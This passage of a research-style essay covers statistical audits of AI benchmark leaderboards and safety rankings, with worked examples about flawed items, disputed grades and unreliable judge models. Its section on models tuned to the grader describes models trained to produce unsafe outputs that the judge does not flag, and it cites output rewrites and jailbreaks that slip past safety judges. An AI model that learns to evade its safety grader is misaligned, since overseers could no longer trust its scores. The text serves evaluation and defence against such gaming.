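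In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate a model's failure rate from a few human labels and many labels from a judge model. They use the human labels to set a plausible range for each of the judge's two error rates, then look for the best estimate within those ranges. This reduced the mean squared error, a measure of how far estimates are from the truth, by up to about 9%. A version that allowed the judge's reliability to vary between groups of outputs reduced it by up to about 30%.

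The estimate can be biased if the ranges are wrong. Each default range has a 75% probability of containing the true rate, so the probability that both do could be as low as 50%. This may be acceptable for estimating a score, but it can't support a 5% risk limit. The method also treats the human labels as correct.

A simpler assumption is that the re-graders' mistakes favour P by at most 3 items net. An auditor with good reason to believe this can test whether P leads the re-grade by more than 3 items. If the sample contains no errors, this raises the number of items needed from 225 to 287. The guarantee then also covers the true order, but only if the assumption is right.

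### Items with no correct answer

Sometimes the benchmark item itself is flawed. The reviewing instructions in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) didn't require reviewers to verify an answer if solving the question would take more than five minutes. They also called for discarding exact-match questions that a model had answered correctly. Like the filter behind ImageNet-Hard, the discard rule tends to keep questions with wrong answer keys.

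Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, later checked all 2,500 questions. They accepted 668 as released and repaired 1,143. They could not settle the other 689, in some cases because experts still disagreed. Yeadon and colleagues found faulty reference answers to 16 of the 99 physics questions they examined closely. They also found questions with more than one defensible answer. The answer to one, about metal fatigue, depends on the assumed maximum number of load cycles. The reference answer is based on ten million, but one million is equally standard.

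Zhai and colleagues ran eight models on the original and repaired versions of the questions and tabulated the scores of seven. On those questions alone, GPT-5.2 rose from third to first after the repairs. Over the whole benchmark, the repairs broke a tie but otherwise left the order unchanged. The models produced new outputs for the repaired questions. An auditor who works with stored outputs can't repair a question, but can drop it, accept every defensible answer, or mark both models wrong.

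The choice can decide which model leads. Take a benchmark with two mathematics items and two physics items:

| Item | P's answer | Q's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics 1 | Right | Wrong |
| Mathematics 2 | Right | Right |
| Physics 1 | Wrong | Right |
| Physics 2 (defective) | One of two defensible answers | Not defensible |

The next table shows P's score followed by Q's. The last column averages the two subject scores, as some leaderboards do:

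| Treatment of the defective item | Average over items | Average of subject scores |
|---|---|---|
| Drop it | 67%, 67% | 50%, 75% |
| Accept either defensible answer | 75%, 50% | 75%, 50% |
| Mark both models wrong | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% |

With subject averages, Q leads if the auditor drops the item, P leads if the auditor accepts either answer, and the two tie if the auditor marks both wrong. With a simple average over items, dropping an item and marking both models wrong always give the same order, because neither model gains on the other.

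Dropping an item makes sense if it doesn't test what it was meant to test, but the dropped items may not be typical. In *TWIST* (2026), a proposed benchmark for conversational memory, two annotators had an agreement score of 0.565, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Dropping 39 disputed items raised the score to 0.851, but 36 of them belonged to one of the benchmark's three item types. *TWIST* warns that the higher figure is not an independent measure of reliability. To avoid favouring a model, reviewers should decide whether an item is defective before they see any outputs.

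Accepting several answers is fairer when the question is ambiguous and each answer follows from a reasonable interpretation, but it takes more work because someone has to list the acceptable answers. Marking both models wrong is simple and keeps the number of items fixed, but it gives no credit for correctly identifying a question as unanswerable.

For a simple average, an auditor can handle dropped items without knowing how many there are in the whole benchmark. The auditor gives each defective item in the sample a re-graded pair score of 1/2, the same as a tie. If the recorded grades favoured P on that item, the change counts as an overstatement. Subject averages are harder to audit this way, because dropping an item changes the weight of every other item in the subject.

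### Confirming an order despite disputes

A cautious auditor can leave a dispute unresolved and confirm P's lead only if it holds under every defensible reading of the outputs. Fuller and colleagues apply the same idea to ballots, letting the record of a ballot list several possible interpretations of an unclear mark. One of their audits lets rival candidates submit competing records. It can establish a winner only if that candidate wins however people read the unclear marks, so some close elections have no provable winner.

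A 2008 election audit in Marin County, California, also allowed for the worst case. Auditors calculated that errors in the provisional ballots could have inflated the margin by at most 191 votes. Hall and colleagues report that the audit still limited the risk to 25% without a full hand count.

To test P's lead on a leaderboard, the auditor gives each disputed output the defensible grade that is worst for P's lead. Suppose a full re-grade agrees with the recorded grades except for nine disputes. In six, P's output may be wrong on an item recorded as a solo success for P, and in the other three, Q's output may be right on an item marked wrong for both models. In the worst case, P's solo successes fall from 40 to 34 and Q's rise from 30 to 33, so the auditor can still confirm P's lead. With one more dispute of either kind, the worst case would be a tie, and the auditor could not confirm the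 lead.

This treatment can be too strict when one question of interpretation affects many items. Suppose experts disagree about whether to accept rounded answers, and the original grader accepted them. P gave rounded answers on 12 of its 40 solo successes, and Q did so on 9 of its 30. P leads by 28 to 21 if the auditor rejects all the rounded answers, and by 40 to 30 if the auditor accepts them all. Choosing the grade least favorable to P on each item would reject P's rounded answers and accept Q's, putting Q ahead by 30 to 28, but no consistent rule would produce those grades.

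The auditor should therefore test P's lead separately under each rule and confirm it only if it passes every test. Because the lead must pass every test, none of the tests needs a stricter risk limit. The same is true when an auditor confirms a winner by testing its lead over each of the other models.

The cautious rule makes narrow leads hard to confirm. Only disputes about P's 340 recorded successes and Q's 170 recorded failures can reduce P's lead. If experts left 7% of those 510 grades in dispute, the rate at which pairs of annotators disagreed about physics answers, the lead could shrink by about 36 items, so P would need to lead by more than seven points to be sure of staying ahead. If discussion and a third opinion reduced the unresolved share to 1%, the lead could shrink by only about 5 items, and P's 10-item lead could survive.

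The auditor has to define "defensible" in advance, or one stubborn re-grader could block any result. Under one workable rule, a grade is defensible if a re-grader justifies it in writing under the rubric and a second expert, who doesn't know the models or the standings, finds the justification reasonable.

If neither P nor Q leads under every defensible reading, even a full re-grade won't settle their order, and the maintainers should list it as unresolved. Alternatively, they can name an adjudicator before the audit to decide the disputed grades. This guarantees a definite result, but the order is then established only under that person's judgement. The maintainers should publish the disputed outputs so that readers can see whether a different judgement would have put Q ahead.

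## Auditing safety rankings

A safety benchmark gives each model prompts that invite harmful answers, and a grader marks every output safe or unsafe. The audit methods still work if a safe output scores 1 and an unsafe one scores 0. But unsafe outputs are usually rare, so the order of two models may depend on a few dozen verdicts among thousands. The most serious grading error is marking an unsafe output safe. Readers may also care more about whether a model's failure rate is below some limit than about which model ranks first, because even the safest model in a table can be too dangerous to use.

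### Confirming which model is safer

Suppose a grader flags model R's output as unsafe on 40 of 10,000 prompts and model S's on 90, and never flags both on the same prompt. R leads by 50 prompts, a gap of 0.005. The claim to test is that R would still have fewer unsafe outputs than S if someone re-graded every output.

If every prompt has the same chance of selection, confirming R's lead at a 5% risk limit takes ln(20) / ln(2/1.995), or 1,197 error-free draws with replacement. Without replacement it takes 1,128. Weighting the draws by the largest overstatement each prompt could hide reduces the work:

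| Recorded grades | Prompts | Largest overstatement per prompt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only S unsafe | 90 | 1 | 90 |
| Both safe | 9,870 | 1/2 | 4,935 |
| Only R unsafe | 40 | 0 | 0 |

The total is 5,025, and an overstatement of 25 would erase R's lead. Each error-free draw therefore multiplies the wealth by 5,025/5,000, or 1.005, and 601 such draws raise it above 20. These draws would cover about 583 different prompts.

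More than 98% of the possible overstatement comes from prompts where both models were graded safe, so an auditor who checked only flagged outputs would miss most of the risk. The weighted design halves the work because, on these prompts, the grader could have missed a failure by R but could not have completely reversed the result.

On these prompts, the auditor can re-grade just R's output and keep S's recorded grade. This is cautious because any failures the grader missed in S's outputs would widen R's lead.

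The figure of 601 draws assumes that the re-grades are correct, that they reveal no errors, and that the auditor always makes the largest bet. If the auditor bets nine tenths of that amount, the audit takes 668 draws when the re-grades reveal no errors. It takes 1,182 when they reveal one failure by R that the original grader missed, on a prompt graded safe for both models.

### Confirming a limit on the failure rate

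A threshold claim concerns one model. To confirm that R is unsafe on fewer than 1% of the prompts, the auditor must show that fewer than 100 of R's 10,000 outputs are unsafe.

The auditor can count all 40 flags as correct without re-grading them, which is the least favourable assumption for R. The claim is then false only if at least 60 of the 9,960 unflagged outputs are unsafe. In that case, the chance of drawing *n* unflagged outputs with replacement and finding none unsafe is at most:

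(9,900 / 9,960)^*n*

This falls below 5% when *n* is 496, so the claim passes if the auditor re-grades 496 random unflagged outputs and finds none unsafe. If the auditor samples without replacement, 484 outputs are enough.

The number of clean re-grades needed is roughly 3 divided by the difference between the limit and the flagged share, here 3/0.006, or about 500. Sampling with replacement, a limit of 2% would take 185 and a limit of 0.5% would take 2,983. Re-grading all 40 flagged outputs first reduces the total number of re-grades if at least six of the flags are false alarms.

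One unsafe output in the sample lengthens the audit but doesn't refute the claim. An auditor who bets nine tenths of the maximum needs 551 draws if none is unsafe and 976 if one is.

Published safety grades often depend on thresholds. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger et al., 2025) describes a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. Its top grade, "Excellent", allows unsafe responses on at most 0.1% of prompts, or ten of 10,000 prompts. Even if the grader flagged none of the 10,000 responses, an auditor would have to re-grade 2,383 of them, drawn without replacement, and find none unsafe to confirm the grade.

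The next grade, "Very Good", requires a system to fail at most half as often as a reference system. If S were the reference, R would qualify, with 40 failures to S's 90, but five missed failures in R's outputs would bring it to exactly half. Confirming that R has fewer than half as many failures as S would take about 6,000 weighted draws, ten times as many as confirming only that R has fewer failures than S.

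### How judges' errors differ between models

Most safety benchmarks use a judge model as the grader. If the judge made errors at the same rates for every model, the order would usually survive. Ghosh and colleagues rely partly on the assumption of equal error rates when they argue that the judge's bias has less effect on grades because the reference system's score has the same bias as the others. But their risk register includes the possibility that the judge makes more errors on some systems than on others. The listed remedy is to analyse the judge's failures and disclose any bias found for each system.

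According to another entry, a judge tuned on the failures of certain systems may not work on new ones. The proposed remedy is to check the judge on a representative sample of each new system's outputs, much like the sampling step of a re-grading audit. According to the register, the judge's false-alarm rate is also reliably low, but according to the main text it is high because the designers prioritized catching unsafe responses.

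MLCommons has since tested a newer judge on responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, report that the judge passed 16.4% of the responses people had labelled unsafe and flagged 37.9% of those they had labelled safe. They warn that these errors may not cancel out when the benchmark compares systems.

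The judge flagged 37.9% of the safe responses and 83.6% of the unsafe ones in the human-labelled set, but those rates can't hold across the whole benchmark. If they did, the judge would have flagged at least 37.9% of the responses to jailbreaks, and it flagged only 18.65%. The human-labelled responses were probably harder to grade than the rest. An auditor therefore can't correct a leaderboard with error rates measured on other outputs, and should sample from the leaderboard's own.

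*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) shows that a change in a judge's strictness can affect some models' scores more than others'. Zhang stored six models' responses to the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench and had one judge model grade them under 12 sets of instructions, which were worded differently but defined harm the same way. The share of responses judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% for DeepSeek V3, but only from 3.2% to 5.2% for GPT-4.1. DeepSeek V3 always ranked as the least safe, but GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4-6 changed places depending on the wording. Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment doesn't show which wording was most accurate.

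The type of prompt matters too. Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna (2026), in *SciIntBench*, tested whether 16 models refuse to help with research misconduct, such as inventing missing data. Each scenario has four improper versions and a legitimate one. Three people independently labelled a sample of 1,000 responses, of which 997 were usable, and the researchers compared the main judge, GPT-5.5, with the majority verdict:

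| Version of the request | Judge agreed with the majority | All three people agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Most overt | 87.5% | 79.5% |
| Overt | 93.0% | 92.5% |
| Covert | 77.7% | 77.2% |
| Most covert | 96.5% | 94.0% |
| Legitimate | 99.0% | 98.0% |

The judge's agreement was 90.8% overall but much lower on covert requests. Agreement was high on the most covert requests, so disguise alone doesn't explain the drop. The most covert and the overt requests ask for a specific product, such as a finished table row, and it is probably easier to see whether a model supplied one. The covert and the most overt requests more often ask for advice, and a response can help with part of a request while discouraging the rest.

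Each model answered 270 covert requests, so at this rate the judge would disagree with the human majority on about 60 of them. The published audit doesn't break the errors down by model, and with about 62 responses per model it could detect only large differences. Meguimtsop and colleagues checked whether judges favour models from their own developer. As a judge, GPT-5.5 gave OpenAI's models a refusal rate 0.98 percentage points higher than a Claude judge did, and gave Anthropic's models a rate 0.10 points higher. That is weak evidence of favouritism, but a one-point bias would be twice R's lead over S.

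*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives a harsher assessment of safety judges, based on 6,642 human labels of responses to jailbreaks. On a subset balanced between harmful and harmless responses, four specialised judges were often little better than chance. One was right 45% of the time on one model's answers to unmodified requests and 58% on another's. People labelled only responses that a fifth judge had flagged, so the sample contains many that are easy to mistake for harmful ones, and the figures exaggerate how unreliable the judges are in ordinary use. The sample also can't show how often the fifth judge missed a harmful response.

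The share of unsafe responses that an automated judge misses can depend on writing style. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite 100 responses, half of them unsafe, as bullet points, news reports or stories. Human verdicts hardly changed, but the share of unsafe responses that HarmBench's judge missed rose from 12% to 36% with the story versions. Another judge, LLaMA Guard, missed no more than before. A model that tends to answer in stories could look safer than its rivals under one judge but not under another.

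*Safer or Luckier?* (2025) found that judges that agreed more with humans were not necessarily less sensitive to superficial features of a response. According to *A Coin Flip for Safety*, that study found that adding an apology to the start of a response could shift judges' preferences by as much as 98%.

### Models tuned to the grader

A developer who can query the judge may train a model until the judge stops flagging its outputs. Some of the improvement will be real, but training also rewards unsafe outputs that the judge does not flag, so missed failures become more common in that model but not in its rivals.

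Suppose R's developer has done this. R actually gives unsafe outputs on 120 prompts, and the judge misses 80 of them. S gives unsafe outputs on 100, and the judge misses 10. The leaderboard shows 40 failures for R and 90 for S, although R is less safe.

The risk limit still holds, because it doesn't depend on how the errors arose or which model they favour. The developer can influence R's outputs, but the maintainers store them before the auditor draws the sample, so the developer can't predict which ones will be drawn. A random sample of 496 of R's unflagged outputs has only about a 2% chance of missing all 80 hidden failures. A review of the outputs that the judge found suspicious could easily miss them all, since R has learned to avoid looking suspicious to that judge.

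Ghosh and colleagues list an even simpler way to exploit a judge. A developer could build the judge into the product as a filter that blocks any output it would flag. The recorded failure rate would then be close to zero, and nearly all the remaining failures would be ones the judge misses.

MLCommons keeps its judge private to try to stop developers from tuning their systems to it. Maple and colleagues publish the judge's rubric and error rates but withhold its component models and instructions. They also exclude models that form part of the judge from the ranking. Re-grading a random sample of outputs would add a check that still works if the withheld details leak.

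The re-grader must not share the judge's weakness. Several other judge models may not be enough, because *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that on some harmful requests, judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. Eiras and colleagues found that deliberate changes to outputs could make some judges pass every unsafe response. Human re-graders are probably better for a model whose developer had access to the judge, though a misleading answer may deceive people too.

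Re-grading can't detect some kinds of tuning. If a developer trains a model to refuse anything resembling the benchmark's topics, the refusals are safe outputs, so even a full re-grade will confirm the model's score. MLCommons discourages this kind of training in its rules and may exclude developers who do it.

### The verification tax

Wang (2026) argues in *The Verification Tax* that AI models become harder to audit as they improve. The paper's mathematics is mainly about calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right on 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence.

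With *m* labelled examples and an error rate of ε, Wang shows that the smallest achievable uncertainty in an estimate of calibration error is proportional, apart from a logarithmic factor, to:

(*L* × ε / *m*)^(1/3)

*L* limits how quickly the difference between confidence and accuracy can change as confidence changes. Because of the cube root, halving the uncertainty takes eight times as many labels.

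The limit on estimating calibration doesn't apply to re-grading stored outputs. Estimating calibration means estimating a separate accuracy for each level of confidence. A re-grading audit only tests a total, such as the number of unsafe outputs in a fixed list, and needs no confidence scores.

Wang recommends treating leaderboard gaps below the calibration limit as ties, and gives a limit of about 11 percentage points for SWE-bench Verified. That is too strict for a table ranked by accuracy, since Wang calculates a limit of 0.6 points for accuracy on MMLU, compared with 2.8 for calibration. Even the accuracy limit, about 4.2 points for P and Q's 500 items, measures uncertainty from sampling the items, which a re-grading audit doesn't address.

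A second result carries over better. Wang shows that no method can detect miscalibration when *m* × ε is well below 1, because the sample will probably contain no errors. Failures are just as easy to miss in a small sample, so confirming a limit on them at 95% confidence requires a sample expected to contain about three failures if the claim were false. In the threshold example, the expected number is 496 × 60/9,960, or 2.99. Wang assumes an unlimited supply of cases, but a leaderboard has a finite list of outputs, so the auditor can always re-grade the rest.

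Confirming the order of two models also takes more draws when both are safer. If R and S were ten times safer, with 4 and 9 flags instead of 40 and 90, the weighted audit would need about 6,000 error-free draws instead of 601.

Wang also proves that no evaluation without correct labels can guarantee a good estimate of calibration, however capable the judge. The proof uses two situations with identical inputs and outputs but different correct labels. Any method that sees only the inputs and outputs must give the same answer in both. This worst-case result doesn't rule out a judge that can work out the right label for itself, but verifying that a judge does so requires some trusted labels, which the re-grades supply in a re-grading audit.

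### What counts as harmful

Re-graders need a definition of "unsafe", and benchmarks use different ones. The simplest graders search each output for refusal phrases and count any output without one as a failure. *PandaGuard* (2025) compared a grader of this kind with judge models on the same outputs and found that the two methods hardly agreed beyond chance, with kappa scores of 0.071 to 0.126, where 1 is perfect agreement. The phrase-based grader reported far more failures than the judge models did.

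More careful definitions also conflict. Maple and colleagues score each response from 0 to 2 on whether it treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable and on whether it helps someone carry it out. For most types of harm, a 2 on either scale makes the response unsafe, so general background information with no endorsement is safe. *A Coin Flip for Safety*, however, counts a response as harmful if it gives some relevant information, even with significant caveats and incomplete instructions. A model that often gives cautious, partial answers would rank lower under the second definition.

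Reviewers can agree on a verdict while disagreeing on the component scores that determine it. When nine reviewers labelled 40 responses for MLCommons, their reliability was 0.88 for the final verdict but only 0.54 and 0.63 for its two components, acceptance and practical help. An auditor should record both component scores so that the maintainers can recalculate the verdicts if they later change the rule for combining them.

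Disagreement also varies with the type of harm. In Zhang's experiment, changing the judge's instructions moved the share of responses graded harmful by up to 39.6 percentage points for copyright requests and by no more than 5.4 points in any other category. Copyright accounts for 100 of HarmBench's 400 requests, so it can strongly influence the overall order. An auditor could test separate claims for copyright and for the other 300 requests, provided they fix both claims before drawing the sample.

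Judge models may be poor re-graders when the rubric departs from common ideas of safety. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 judges and found that they seldom changed their verdicts when the context or the definition of safety conflicted with their assumptions. A hospital that wants its assistant to discuss dangerous drug doses with doctors, for example, should not assume that a judge will follow the hospital's rubric.

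When failures are rare, a small share of disputed grades can change a ranking. R leads S by 50 prompts, so disputes over 0.5% of R's unflagged outputs could erase its lead if the auditor resolved them all against R. Re-graders may also mistake safe outputs for unsafe ones. If they do this for 1% of safe outputs, the chance that 496 safe outputs all pass is less than 1%, and the audit would almost never confirm the limit at the planned sample size. Having two people grade each output, and a third settle disagreements, would make such mistakes rarer, but the threshold example would then take at least 992 gradings.
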